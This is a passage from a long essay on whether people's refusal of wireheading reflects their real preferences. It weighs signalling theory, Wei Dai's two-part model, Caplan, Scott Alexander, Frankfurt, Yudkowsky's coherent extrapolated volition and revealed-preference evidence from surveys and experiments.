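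People hide such motives because others judge them by their motives. For example, people forgive an accidental blow but not a deliberate one. Hanson therefore compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions someone else made. He allows that the usual reasons are sometimes true, and compares them to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

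If the same is true of wireheading, some people refuse because they care about their friends, and a larger number refuse because they want to be seen to care. But Hanson's case about education rests on the puzzling facts, and those who call refusing wireheading a signal have mostly not presented similar facts. They could look for people whose answers change with the audience, such as those who refuse in front of friends and accept in private. Without such evidence, they have only a motive that might explain the refusals, and a motive like that can be found for almost anything people say.

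### Wei Dai's two-part model

In December 2009, a month before denisbider's post, Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* turned Hanson's ideas into a toy model of a person with an unconscious part and a conscious part. The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power, but it can't act or speak. It can only give the conscious part pleasure and pain, and change which things the conscious part wants for their own sake. The conscious part decides what the person does and says. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want, and it normally doesn't know it is being manipulated.

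For example, the unconscious part might make someone obsessed with number theory because mathematics is a good way to gain status. She would say, truthfully, that she loves numbers for their own sake. If her prospects changed, she might suddenly decide that abstract mathematics was a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, without knowing why.

Suppose somebody offers her a wire. Her conscious part wants pleasure and controls her actions, so it would accept if it had no other values. But a wirehead has little chance of sex, status or power. To stop her from accepting, her unconscious part must already have given her an aversion to wireheading that outweighs the pleasure. The model therefore predicts someone who wants pleasure, refuses to be a wirehead and "doesn't quite know why". Many of the people denisbider complained about fit that description.

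This model implies that the mathematician's refusal is sincere, though people sometimes take it to show the opposite. Theo refuses in order to impress his friends, and he might well use a wire if they wouldn't find out. The mathematician's aversion serves to keep her off the wire, so she would refuse a real one even when alone. The model explains where her aversion came from and predicts that she will act as she says.

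Commenters raised several objections to the model. One pointed out that if the unconscious part could withhold pain whenever pain didn't serve its purposes, torture wouldn't hurt. The same commenter doubted that a mind seeking status and sex would sensibly choose mathematics, which has attracted far more people and talent than the available status could justify. Isaac Newton gained enormous status but had no children. The commenter thought people probably have a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, which sometimes leads them to take up model trains or number theory.

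The model is also very flexible. Another commenter reported giving up computer games when the unconscious part "realized" that they brought no status in the real world. Somebody replied that LessWrong didn't bring any either. If the model can explain both why people give up a pastime and why they continue it, neither observation tests it. But Wei Dai presented it as a simplified case for anyone hoping to extrapolate human values. It works well for that purpose, because it is far from obvious which part's wishes should be included in the extrapolated values of a person divided this way.

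### Other explanations of the aversion

*Wireheading Done Right* suggests that people reject hedonism to look sophisticated. This could work as a signal among philosophers, since it takes effort to learn the objections to hedonism and defend them against a clever opponent. But anyone can say that there is more to life than pleasure, so saying it shows very little. The charge also applies to people who defend hedonism. *Wireheading Done Right* invites its readers to be "meta-contrarian" and reconsider an unfashionable view, and defending such a view is another way to look clever. On a forum whose users admired people for following arithmetic to unwelcome conclusions, accepting wireheading may have been the more impressive choice.

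denisbider's own explanation, that the aversion protects people who have to master their environment, doesn't involve an audience. Such an aversion would have been useful even to a castaway on an island. The signalling theory predicts that the castaway's aversion would weaken, since there is nobody to impress, whereas denisbider's predicts that it would last as long as the castaway had to find food.

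denisbider's inference that people can drop the aversion once an AI looks after them would be reasonable for someone whose aversion is a conclusion about danger. If you avoid bliss only because you would forget to eat, and the AI will feed you, then you have no reason left to avoid it. But a feeling doesn't disappear when it stops being useful. Someone who lives on the tenth floor of a modern building may still be terrified of snakes. If the aversion to wireheading is like that, the AI could make it unnecessary and people would still have it.

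### Does it matter where a value came from?

Defenders of wireheading often argue from the origin of people's aversion to it that people don't really value what they say they value, or would stop valuing it if they knew the origin. This kind of argument works well against many beliefs. If you learn that you believe a bridge is safe only because somebody hypnotized you, you have good reason to have the bridge checked. Your belief was supposed to match the state of the bridge, and hypnosis has no connection with that. A desire doesn't have to match anything in the same way, so learning where it came from need not show that it is mistaken.

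One commenter on Wei Dai's model argued that a man who met his wife because he missed a train doesn't love her any less for knowing that they met by accident. In the same way, Wei Dai's mathematician really does love numbers, even though status explains why he does.

Hanson discussed a similar case with the philosopher Agnes Callard in the *Hidden Motives* episode of Minds Almost Meeting. He distinguished distal motives, such as the evolutionary pressures that shaped a behaviour, from proximate motives, which are the plans in a person's head. Callard's example was sexual desire, which evolved because it led to children. Many people want sex but not children, and she doubted that learning about evolution would change their desire much. She said that what she feels she is after is so different from the reason the desire evolved that the evolutionary explanation teaches her nothing about it.

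Hanson thought that such knowledge could change people a little. He gave the example of a man who finds a stripper less attractive when he notices that she has no interest in him. He also said that he worries less about seeing a doctor quickly now that he thinks medicine is mostly a way for people to show that they care about each other. But both examples are about learning whether a desire will be satisfied, rather than where it came from. The man learns how the woman feels about him, and Hanson has concluded that medicine does less for health than people suppose. Someone who refuses wireheading for her brother's sake would likewise reconsider if she learned that he didn't care about her. If she learned instead that evolution gave people brotherly affection so that they would protect their relatives' genes, she would be learning about the origin of her desire.

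Hanson also conceded that most people who have read his book haven't changed their behaviour much. He thought people could come to see themselves in this way to some extent, but probably not very far. This is a problem for the third step of the argument for wireheading, which says that reflection would remove the influence of signalling. If Hanson is right about both the hidden motives and his readers, knowing about a hidden motive usually doesn't remove it.

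Another difficulty is that the desire for pleasure has an origin too. In Wei Dai's model, the unconscious part of the mind uses both pleasure and the aversion to wireheading to control the conscious part. If we disregard the aversion because it is a tool, we should also disregard the desire for pleasure. That would leave only the desires for health, sex, status and power, and someone with only those desires would have no reason to wirehead. In this model, disregarding everything that serves a hidden purpose weakens the case for wireheading.

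Defenders of wireheading therefore need a reason to treat pleasure differently. They might say that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good, wherever the desire for it came from. That may be true, but it is an argument for hedonism that does not depend on whether stated values are signals.

Proponents of the argument might say instead that signalling is a worse origin for values than evolution in general, because signals can exist to mislead people. We trust a witness less if he has something to gain by lying. This is a good reason to doubt what Theo says he would do, but not to disregard an aversion that somebody actually has.

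A third possible reason to give pleasure more weight is that the desire for it is permanent, while other interests come and go with a person's chances of status. The mathematician may give up mathematics for politics, but she will always want to feel good. Her aversion to wireheading should be just as permanent, though, because becoming a wirehead would never help her gain status or power.

### What if people enjoy signalling?

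Cowen replied to Hanson that perhaps signalling is "what people actually enjoy". If it accounts for 90 percent of what they do, he argued, it must have become part of what they want, and a good society would give them as many chances to signal as possible.

Hanson largely agreed that if people are built to show off, a world that lets them do so is in some sense a great one. He objected to the harm that showing off does to others. He imagined a world in which men prove their strength by fighting every day, and perhaps enjoy it until they die at 25.

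Cowen's reply counts against the claim that signalling is a reason to discount what people say they want. If Hannah enjoys having a good reputation among her friends, then it is one of the things she wants. denisbider would answer that a wire could give her the same enjoyment without the friends. That answer works only if she wants just the enjoyment, and signalling gives us no reason to think so. She may want her friends to actually think well of her, as a father who buys life insurance wants his children to actually have the money.

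Hanson's concern about harm suggests a better argument for wireheading. In Spence's example, if half the applicants are in each group and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When education becomes a signal, the less productive applicants get 1, and the more productive ones are left with 1.25 after paying for their education. Everyone is worse off, but no one can do better by changing their behavior alone. Perhaps people refuse bliss for a similar reason. Each person might prefer it but not want to look like the first to abandon their friends, and an AI could solve the problem by offering bliss to everyone at once.

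This argument doesn't require anybody to be lying or self-deceived. We could test it on Ruth, who wants to finish her boat, by asking whether she would accept the wire if her brother stayed as he is, and he and everyone else went on thinking just as well of her. If she still refused, she wouldn't be doing it for their good opinion. It would be less fair to ask whether she would accept if everyone else did too. Her brother would then also be on a wire, so she might say yes because she had nobody to finish the boat with, not because she had only been protecting her reputation.

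## Whose wishes count when ideals and hidden motives conflict

Suppose Ruth's refusal is mostly for show. She believes she would rather finish the boat, but a part of her mind that she can't observe cares mainly about what people think of her. An AI meant to help her may know why she refuses the wire, but it still has to decide which of her wishes to act on.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this kind of conflict in July 2003 on the Extropians list, an email forum for people with high hopes for future technology. Yudkowsky published his proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes the following year.

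### The 2003 exchange

Hanson (2003), in *Re: Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?*, described two classic ways to find out what people "really" want. One is to see what makes them happy. The other is to tell them the facts, briefly and in private, with enough evidence to persuade a neutral observer, and see what they choose. Hanson expected people informed this way to choose status and power over the good of their "tribe". He wrote that most people believe they want to help the tribe, but that this belief affects little beyond what they say and what others will see them do.

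Yudkowsky guessed that most people would choose the tribe, or would feel guilty if they didn't. He took the guilt as a sign that further reflection would move them towards the tribe. Hanson agreed that many would feel guilty but wasn't sure that their guilt showed this. His doubt was reasonable, since people can feel guilty about eating meat for decades without giving it up.

Hanson's two tests could give different answers about Ruth. If the wire works, the happiness test favours it almost by definition, whether or not her refusal is a signal. For the informed-choice test, someone would explain to her in private how much of her refusal is for show, then offer her the wire on terms that kept it secret from her friends, and she might still refuse.

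Yudkowsky rejected both tests, though he thought informed choice came closer. He said that people, if asked what kind of person they wanted to be, would call altruism the most important part of themselves, and he saw no reason for a friend to contradict them. He accepted that the part of the mind that deliberates might be weak, but he still identified it with the person he wanted to help.

Hanson called this the heart of their dispute. He compared it to arguing about whether a computer copy of your mind would really be you, which is partly a choice of definition. If Yudkowsky gave no criterion for his choice and declared it true by definition, "then there isn't much more to talk about". The complaint is fair, but it applies to Hanson's tests as well, because someone who holds that people really want whatever makes them happy has also made a choice and needs to justify it.

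Three days later, in *The End of Hypocrisy?*, Hanson (2003) asked whether people who became less hypocritical would raise their actions to match their ideals or lower their ideals to match their actions. Some people do each, he wrote, but they are a clear minority. Preaching had not achieved much, and he saw little evidence that the people who best understood self-deception were any less hypocritical. An AI that extrapolates someone's wishes can't leave the question open, because it has to act on some answer.

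### Caplan's drinker

The economist Bryan Caplan would judge what people want by their actions. On the economics site Econlib (2007), he described a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family, Caplan argued, he probably won't admit it, because people pity a drunk who calls himself a fool and are horrified by one who says he likes Jack Daniel's better than his wife. He can keep drinking whichever he says. Caplan thought that much, perhaps most, of what people say about their lack of self-control was social desirability bias of this kind.

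He proposed a test, which he repeats in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*: if pointing a gun at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, then he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. But the test only shows what the man can do, and doesn't settle which of his wishes is really his. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that someone with a broken foot might also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Most people would also start or stop wireheading at gunpoint, so the test can't tell us which they really want.

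Scott Alexander objected in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) that Caplan sorts people by his assumptions about what causes their behaviour. In his example, Alice and Bob both work short hours, call in sick and lie in bed all day, yet Caplan calls Alice's problem a preference and Bob's a constraint.

Caplan also looked at whether people would risk money on their stated goals. When a company called stickK was about to offer contracts under which customers lose money if they fail to reach a goal such as losing weight, he predicted that this would remain a niche market, because most people who say they want to change don't. By 2014 the company was advertising that it had $17,143,845 "on the line", which Caplan (Econlib, 2014) called impressive for a start-up but an "abject failure" by national standards.

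One of his readers had already noticed a problem with this evidence. A contract is worth signing only if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the risk of losing the money. Suppose being sober is worth $2,000 to a man who has a 20 percent chance of managing it alone and a 35 percent chance with $500 at stake. The contract gains him 0.15 × $2,000 = $300 on average and costs him 0.65 × $500 = $325, so he should turn it down even though he wants to be sober. People may also get this kind of help elsewhere. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) describes how employers, schools and businesses impose rules that help people control themselves, usually without advertising the fact. People choose these rules indirectly when they join.

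Some heavy drinkers in Chennai did pay for an incentive to stay sober. In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers who visited an office every day for three weeks. Some of them could choose how he paid them for the next six visits. One option was 120 rupees for arriving sober and 60 for arriving with alcohol on their breath, and the other was a flat payment. When the flat payment was 120 rupees, the sobriety option could only match or reduce their pay, but about half of these men chose it. When the flat payment was 150, about a third still did, giving up at least 30 rupees a day, or roughly a tenth of their earnings.

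A man who only wanted to look repentant could have said he was sorry without giving up any money. These men made their choices in front of the researchers, so some may have wanted to impress them, but a tenth of one's income is a lot to pay for that. But the sobriety payments hardly changed how much the men drank overall, and mostly led them to drink later in the day. Schilbach also notes that people in most other studies would pay very little for such help. In one, 59 percent of American students accepted a restriction on their future choices when it was free, but only 9 percent did when it cost 25 cents.

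### Two accounts of the same facts

Alexander used to find Caplan's explanation plausible. But in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), he asked which part of the drinker's mind is supposed to prefer whiskey to his family, and concluded that the theory was meaningless.

On what he calls the Naive Theory, the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force hijacks his actions. On the Cynic's Theory, the drinker really wants to drink, but his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts and makes him believe otherwise. In both, the conscious mind determines what he says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. The theories differ only in which mind's wishes count as real.

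This is a strong argument against a cynic who believes in self-deception. It is weaker against Caplan's original example, because a man who knows that he prefers alcohol and won't admit it is lying. We would expect a liar to stop pretending when he is alone, and never to pay for help he doesn't want. Alexander reports that he had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. He also observes that dieters don't bring out the cupcakes as soon as nobody is looking, and that they feel guilty if they do. Together with the Chennai results, this suggests that many people with the problem Caplan describes aren't lying, and so the equivalence holds for them.

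If it does, learning more facts about the drinker won't settle which of his wishes to respect. Alexander also describes a wealthy woman who belongs to several environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling SUV. A government could raise her taxes because of her ideals or leave them alone because of what she drives, and in either case claim to be giving her what she really wants.

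Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational, informed by morality and capable of experience. Hanson and others called this biased and said the fair solution was to compromise with the unconscious. Alexander later replied that one can negotiate only with something that has preferences, and that the unconscious has only tendencies, much as a tornado may destroy a town without wanting to.

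He illustrated the difference with imaginary buttons. A dieter feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him, but he would have no urge to press a button that sent a cookie straight to his stomach. He would gladly press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, and would avoid a button that took away the ambition.

We could offer Ruth similar buttons. She might press one that removed her squeamishness about electrodes but refuse one that made her stop caring about the boat. By Alexander's standard, her squeamishness would then be an urge, and her wish to restore the boat would be a genuine preference.

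The line between ideals and hidden motives isn't always clear. One commenter replied that a person who craves heroin will think of creative new ways to get it, so a craving can steer someone towards a goal much as an ambition does. Another commenter hated procrastinating but avoided techniques for stopping because they might work.

A third objection, which matters more for wireheading, is that people's conscious moral principles are partly guesses about intuitions that come from the unconscious. When a philosopher shows that a principle has a horrible implication, people often feel the horror first and then revise the principle. A utilitarian might reason his way to hedonism but still recoil from the wire. If we always side with the conscious mind, he should become a wirehead, because his refusal comes from his unconscious, even though the same rule would protect Ruth's refusal.

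### Wanting to want something

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered another way to divide a person's wishes. A first-order desire is for something like a drink, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. Frankfurt was especially interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that he thought every person has such volitions, and that he called a creature with none a "wanton". A wanton acts on its desires and "does not care about his will".

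An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he does something he wants to do, but he acts on a desire he wishes did not move him. The woman who begged her family to hide the dial that controlled her electrode probably had this conflict, but a contented wirehead who approved of his own craving would not.

This gives an AI a better way to choose among Ruth's wishes than dividing her mind into conscious and unconscious parts, because many of the desires she would disown are conscious. It also gives a reason for Yudkowsky's choice in 2003. If a person rejects a desire and tries not to act on it, anyone who satisfies it for her is siding against her.

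But the wish to be a better person is about the most flattering wish anyone can profess, so if people signal constantly, we should expect them to signal about this too. Sincere second-order desires can also result from pressure. A man whose parents punished him for enjoying himself might now be ashamed of wanting pleasure and wish he didn't want it at all. It isn't obvious that this wish is more his own than his desire for pleasure. The AI would have to work out whether he would keep the wish if he understood where it came from and no longer feared the punishment.

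### One mathematician, three ways to read her

In Wei Dai's model, a person has an unconscious part that seeks status and a conscious part. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* lists three ways to decide what such a person wants: we could treat both parts as one agent, count only the conscious part, or look for a compromise between them.

Let Irene be the woman whose unconscious part has made her love number theory. An AI can give her a wire, a quiet career in mathematics or a successful one in politics. Suppose the wire would give her 100 units of pleasure, mathematics 20 and politics 30. Her conscious part adds 50 to mathematics for her love of numbers and subtracts 150 from the wire for her aversion to it. Her unconscious part scores each life by how it affects her health, sex life, status and power.

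| Life | Unconscious part | Conscious part | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | 0 | −50 | −25 |
| Mathematics | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Politics | 80 | 30 | 55 |

Wei Dai suggests that if Irene is one agent, the goals of her unconscious part are her real ones and her love of numbers is only a means to them. Any mind contains subroutines with narrow goals, and we don't usually treat those goals as what the whole mind wants. On this view, the AI should send Irene into politics, which would baffle her, since she has never wanted a political career and would sincerely say so.

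If only the conscious part counts, she stays in mathematics. Wei Dai supports this option on the grounds that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and that the conscious part runs her daily life and might even escape control, for example by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the unconscious part had time to remove its altruism. He worries that the conscious part's values can change. Suppose that next year her unconscious part moves the 50 points from mathematics to politics. Mathematics would then score 20 and politics 80, so the AI's answer would depend on when it asked. Her love of numbers is real while it lasts, wherever it came from, but that doesn't help an AI that has to make a permanent decision.

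A compromise depends on how much weight each part gets. With equal weights, politics wins narrowly. If the unconscious part's share falls below four ninths, mathematics wins. There is no obvious way to put the two parts' scores on the same scale, so the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wei Dai thought the compromise came closest to Hanson's view and admitted that he didn't understand the rationale for it. In practice, an AI might do better by looking for a life that suits both parts of Irene, such as life as a famous mathematician.

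Both parts of Irene rank the wire last, so it loses under all three options and would lose under any other weighting of the two parts. The numbers are invented, but the ranking follows from the model, since a wirehead gets no status, sex or power. Exposing Irene's hidden motives may show that she is vainer than she thought, but it gives no reason to think she secretly wants bliss. When Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2003 about what people prefer, the options were likewise status and the good of the tribe, not pleasure.

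The wire wins only if we count just Irene's conscious part and then delete the love of numbers and the aversion because her unconscious part put them there. Only pleasure is then left, and it favors the wire by 100 to 30. But by that rule we should delete pleasure too, since it is another of the unconscious part's tools.

Caplan's drinker is a better model for a defender of wireheading, because his hidden motive is an appetite. If everyone were like him, exposing their hidden motives might well strengthen the case for wireheading. But he gives up nothing by making excuses, and he can go on drinking while people pity him. If he also wants their good opinion, he would have to weigh that against the pleasure of a wire. His case also doesn't show that the same appetite lies behind Irene's love of numbers or Ruth's attachment to her brother.

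### When people want different things

Even if the AI could work out what each person wants, people might want different things. Hanson thought that people's ideals vary more than their actions do. His examples of ideals included racial purity, revenge on old enemies and a natural world without humans. If he is right, an AI that follows people's ideals will find less agreement among them than one that follows their behaviour.

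In Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), agreement on a wish counts for more when more people share it, when they feel strongly about it or have a settled philosophy behind it, and when few others strongly oppose it. Contradictory wishes count for less. He didn't want a simple majority to settle disagreements, and wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent.

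He gave no formula, but we can multiply each group's percentage by how strongly it feels and halve the result if its wish is muddled. Suppose 60 percent of people mildly favour bliss for everyone, with strength 1, but their wish is muddled because they would feel degraded if they got it and cheated if they didn't. They score 60 × 1 × ½ = 30. If another 10 percent oppose it with strength 5 and their wish isn't muddled, they score 10 × 5 = 50 and block it.

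Yudkowsky also wanted steering humanity into a specific future to require more agreement than ruling one out. Because so many futures are possible, choosing one for everyone overrides far more of what people might want than forbidding one does. Wireheading everyone would be a very specific future, whereas a ban on forced wireheading would leave nearly everything else open, including voluntary wireheading. So under these rules, people who refuse wireheading wouldn't need to outnumber those who want it for everyone in order to stop it from being imposed.

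This protection is weak because the AI's initial design might have to omit these rules. Yudkowsky also refused to write a list of rights into the design because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He admitted that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. A determined majority of hedonists could presumably do the same to people who refuse bliss. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not change its plans.

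An alternative is to give each person what they want, which Yudkowsky thought might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. Humanity could begin with a collective decision and use it to give everyone control of their own life, but if it began with separate individual wishes, it would have no way to revise the rules for how those wishes interact. He also worried about infants, whose own wishes might not include growing up.

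CEV doesn't guarantee an answer, either. If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to report that humanity has no wish in CEV's sense, rather than force a result. But people who disagree about wireheading for themselves might still agree on a policy. A man who would love to be a wirehead might not want his neighbour to become one, and Ruth can refuse the wire without wanting to ban it. denisbider's plan requires people to want bliss for everyone, including those who would refuse it. Even if 90 percent of people would choose the wire for themselves, they might not want to impose it on the rest.

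The question the AI asks also matters. In his first message, Hanson observed that a person may buy foreign goods and then vote to keep them out of the country. Someone might likewise vote to ban wires and buy one the same week. An AI that treats extrapolated wishes as votes may respond mostly to people's high-minded ideals, while one that lets people choose for themselves will respond to what they buy.

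Suppose the AI does let people choose, and Ruth's brother chooses the wire. Nobody has forced anything on Ruth, but she has lost the person she wanted to finish the boat with. Yudkowsky once believed that no one should affect anyone else without their consent, even slightly. By 2004 he was no longer sure, because he thought that much of human nature would disappear if such effects were ruled out. He left the question of how much say people like Ruth should have to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

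## What people's choices reveal about pleasure

If a man votes to ban wireheading devices and buys one the same week, many economists would say that the purchase shows what he wants. According to the theory of revealed preference, people show what they want by what they choose when they could have chosen something else. The theory gives no weight to what people say, because they can say it without giving anything up. Defenders of wireheading have good reason to like this theory, because much of the evidence against them comes from what people say.

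### What a purchase shows

The economist Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938. At the time, economists explained choices by utility, a quantity most of them thought nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to do without utility and start from observable choices, as Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. If you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal a preference for the one you bought. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that you not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

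Suppose Omar spends his spare money on wine and on train tickets to visit his sister. Basket A is two bottles and four tickets, and basket B is six bottles and two tickets.

| Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| January: wine £10, ticket £20 | £100 | £100 |
| June, if tickets go up: wine £10, ticket £30 | £140 | £120 |
| June, if wine goes up: wine £15, ticket £20 | £110 | £130 |

In January Omar buys A when he could have bought B for the same money, so he prefers A. If ticket prices rise and he buys B in June for £120, he hasn't contradicted himself, because A now costs more than £120. But if wine prices rise instead and he buys B for £130 when A costs £110, he breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. Either his tastes have changed or his choices don't come from one stable ranking.

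In 1967 Sydney Afriat extended this kind of test to any finite list of purchases. He showed that someone who passes the test behaves as if maximizing some utility function, as *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains. A utility function only ranks options, so passing the test doesn't show that someone is pursuing pleasure. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that utility isn't something people seek or accumulate, and that people who consistently pursued pain could satisfy the axioms too. Omar's purchases would pass the test equally well whether he wanted his sister's company, a pleasant feeling on the train or his mother's approval. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes Samuelson's own warning that nothing in his paper touched on the problem of welfare.

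### Choices and beliefs

Daniel Hausman's main objection to the theory is that choices reveal preferences only if we also know what the person believes. Beck illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Someone who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make poor predictions about what she will eat next.

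The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Hausman has found a real problem but treats belief too much as all or nothing. Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* uses the example of an apple that might be made of wax. Whether you take it depends on how likely you think that is and how much you would mind. The same is true of drugs. Suppose Lena and Marcus both value a month of chemical bliss at 50 points and losing their families at minus 500. Lena thinks she has a 5 percent chance of becoming addicted and losing her family, so the drug is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to her and she takes it. Marcus puts his chance at 20 percent, so it is worth 50 − 100 = −50 to him and he refuses. Someone who saw only their choices would think Lena cares more about pleasure, even though she and Marcus want the same things.

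Some philosophers still defend the view that preferences are just patterns in choice. One attraction is that economists, who mostly have data about choices, needn't infer anything further about people's minds. Beck replies that avoiding this inference is of little use if the resulting preferences predict badly in new situations. This matters a great deal for wireheading, since nobody has been in the situation under dispute.

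Schwarz also points out that it can be hard to tell what a person chose. If you take an apple and leave a banana, perhaps you prefer apples, or perhaps you wanted to leave the banana for Schwarz. The same problem affects the example of World of Warcraft, cited by the commenter who thought stated refusals worthless because its players give up large parts of their lives to it. They play with and against other people and work for months towards difficult goals, so a player who stays in all weekend has chosen company and achievement as well as excitement, and a wire could supply only the excitement.

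### An offer nobody has had

Nobody has had the chance to choose wireheading that is safe, enjoyable and permanent. Robert Heath's patients, who could press a button to stimulate their own brains, were ill and had the button only for hours. Heroin wears off, and addiction to it ruins lives. Games and social media are legal and cheap, but they give far less pleasure than wireheading would. All the behavioural evidence is therefore indirect, and every case we can compare with wireheading differs from it in several ways besides the amount of pleasure.

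Hausman notes that revealed preference theory limits preferences to options among which people can actually choose. People can't currently choose wireheading, so a strict believer in the theory must accept that nobody has a preference about it yet. On that view, the claim that people secretly want wireheading is as empty as their statements that they don't.

One can instead ask people what they would choose, but their answers may differ from their real choices, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. For example, people often say they would pay more to protect a forest than they actually do. If refusing the wire is mostly a way to look good, more people would accept a real one than say they would. But the bias could also run the other way, because ticking "yes" on a form is easier than saying goodbye to one's children and having the surgery.

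A real choice isn't always better evidence, either. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, note that temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family can lead people to choose something other than what they prefer. A mother might also refuse the wire because she couldn't bear to decide to leave, yet be glad if it simply happened to her, which her refusal wouldn't reveal.

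### Choosing the less happy option

The same economists tested whether people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. They gave hypothetical choices to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. The economists asked others only one of the two questions, to check whether asking both distorted the answers.

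The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. This supports hedonism less than it seems to, because in most everyday choices the more pleasant option is also the one that best serves whatever else a person cares about. And as Butler saw, people enjoy getting what they already want, so they may expect to be happy with something because they want it, and the agreement can't show whether the desire or the expectation came first.

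The disagreements are more informative. These are some of them, with the percentage of people who would choose an option although they expected the other to make them happier:

| Choice | Chose the first, expected more happiness from the second | Chose the second, expected more happiness from the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (students) | 1% | 23% |
| A city with friends or higher pay (patients) | 2% | 14% |
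| An interesting internship or a boring one that helps a career (students) | 3% | 35% |
| A more selective college or a better social life (students) | 22% | 3% |
| A concert or a friend's birthday dinner (students) | 7% | 15% |
| An apple or an orange (students) | 2% | 3% |

The student figures leave out people who expected no difference in happiness. The researchers included the fruit as a test because the choice affects hardly anything but enjoyment. As they predicted, the two answers rarely differed there. In the other rows, the answers differed mostly in one direction, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers asked the students about such reversals, only 7 percent said that any they had made were mistakes, and 23 percent thought they would regret them.

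These results count against the view that people aim only at their own happiness. But people mostly gave up happiness for money and careers, which aren't really the ideals that opponents of wireheading have in mind. Fourteen percent of the patients said they would move away from their friends for higher pay, even though they expected to be less happy. The signalling theory doesn't easily explain this unflattering answer, since people trying to impress the researchers would presumably have claimed to choose their friends.

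The students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life, so the researchers could estimate what else influenced their choices. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale for choice. The corresponding figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 percent. For the choice between internships, however, adding them raised the figure from 24 to 37 percent. Expected happiness predicted choices less well in the decisions that the researchers had modelled on important ones in students' lives, and choosing to spend the rest of one's life on a wire would also be an important decision.

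A hedonist could reply that people accept a boring internship to be happier later. The evidence for this is weak. Some students rated how each option would make them feel in the next few minutes, and others rated how happy it would make their life as a whole. If students were giving up happiness now for more of it later, the second group should have shown far fewer reversals, but the rate was 22 percent in both groups.

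Expected life satisfaction predicted people's choices somewhat better than expected day-to-day happiness did. In Denver, people's choices differed from what they thought would make them more *satisfied with life* 11 percent of the time, and from what they thought would make them *feel happier* in a typical week 17 percent of the time. The weekly feeling is closer to what a wire provides, since a person can be satisfied with life because their children are doing well.

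The researchers describe two views that their results might help reconcile. One is that people would choose happiness if they predicted its causes correctly. The other is that even well-informed people would trade some happiness for other things. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* interprets the research as showing that even very well-informed people don't always put happiness first. The survey doesn't quite show that, because participants were guessing what would make them happy and nobody corrected them. But they chose options they didn't expect to make them happiest, and it isn't obvious that better predictions would have changed their choices.

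The researchers also asked some participants which option they would *want themselves* to choose, which is close to asking about the people they wish they were. In 28 percent of cases, their answer differed from what they thought they would choose. The other aspects of life still mattered when the researchers used these answers, so the willingness to give up happiness isn't just weakness of will.

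None of the options offered anything like bliss, though. Someone who would give up a little happiness for $60,000 a year might not give up a thousand times as much happiness. People's choices do depend on how much is at stake. Some of the patients compared two careers in painting, one bringing fame after death and the other more money, at three levels of pay. At any given level, about 12 percent chose the career they expected to make them less happy, but 22 percent of those who responded consistently to the pay did so at one or more levels. Many people who now choose against happiness might switch if the gain in happiness were large enough.

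### Drugs and cashew nuts

Drugs can make people want them without liking them, as in the experiments where cocaine addicts worked for doses too low to feel. Heroin users who risk prison and death for the drug may have stopped enjoying it years ago, so the risks they take may not show that people want pleasure more than they admit.

Most people never try heroin, and many who do later give it up. This doesn't show that they would all reject wireheading, because heroin is a bad choice even for someone who cares only about pleasure. Withdrawal and prison are both miserable. A consistent hedonist would avoid the drug or quit, but might still accept a wire that had neither drawback.

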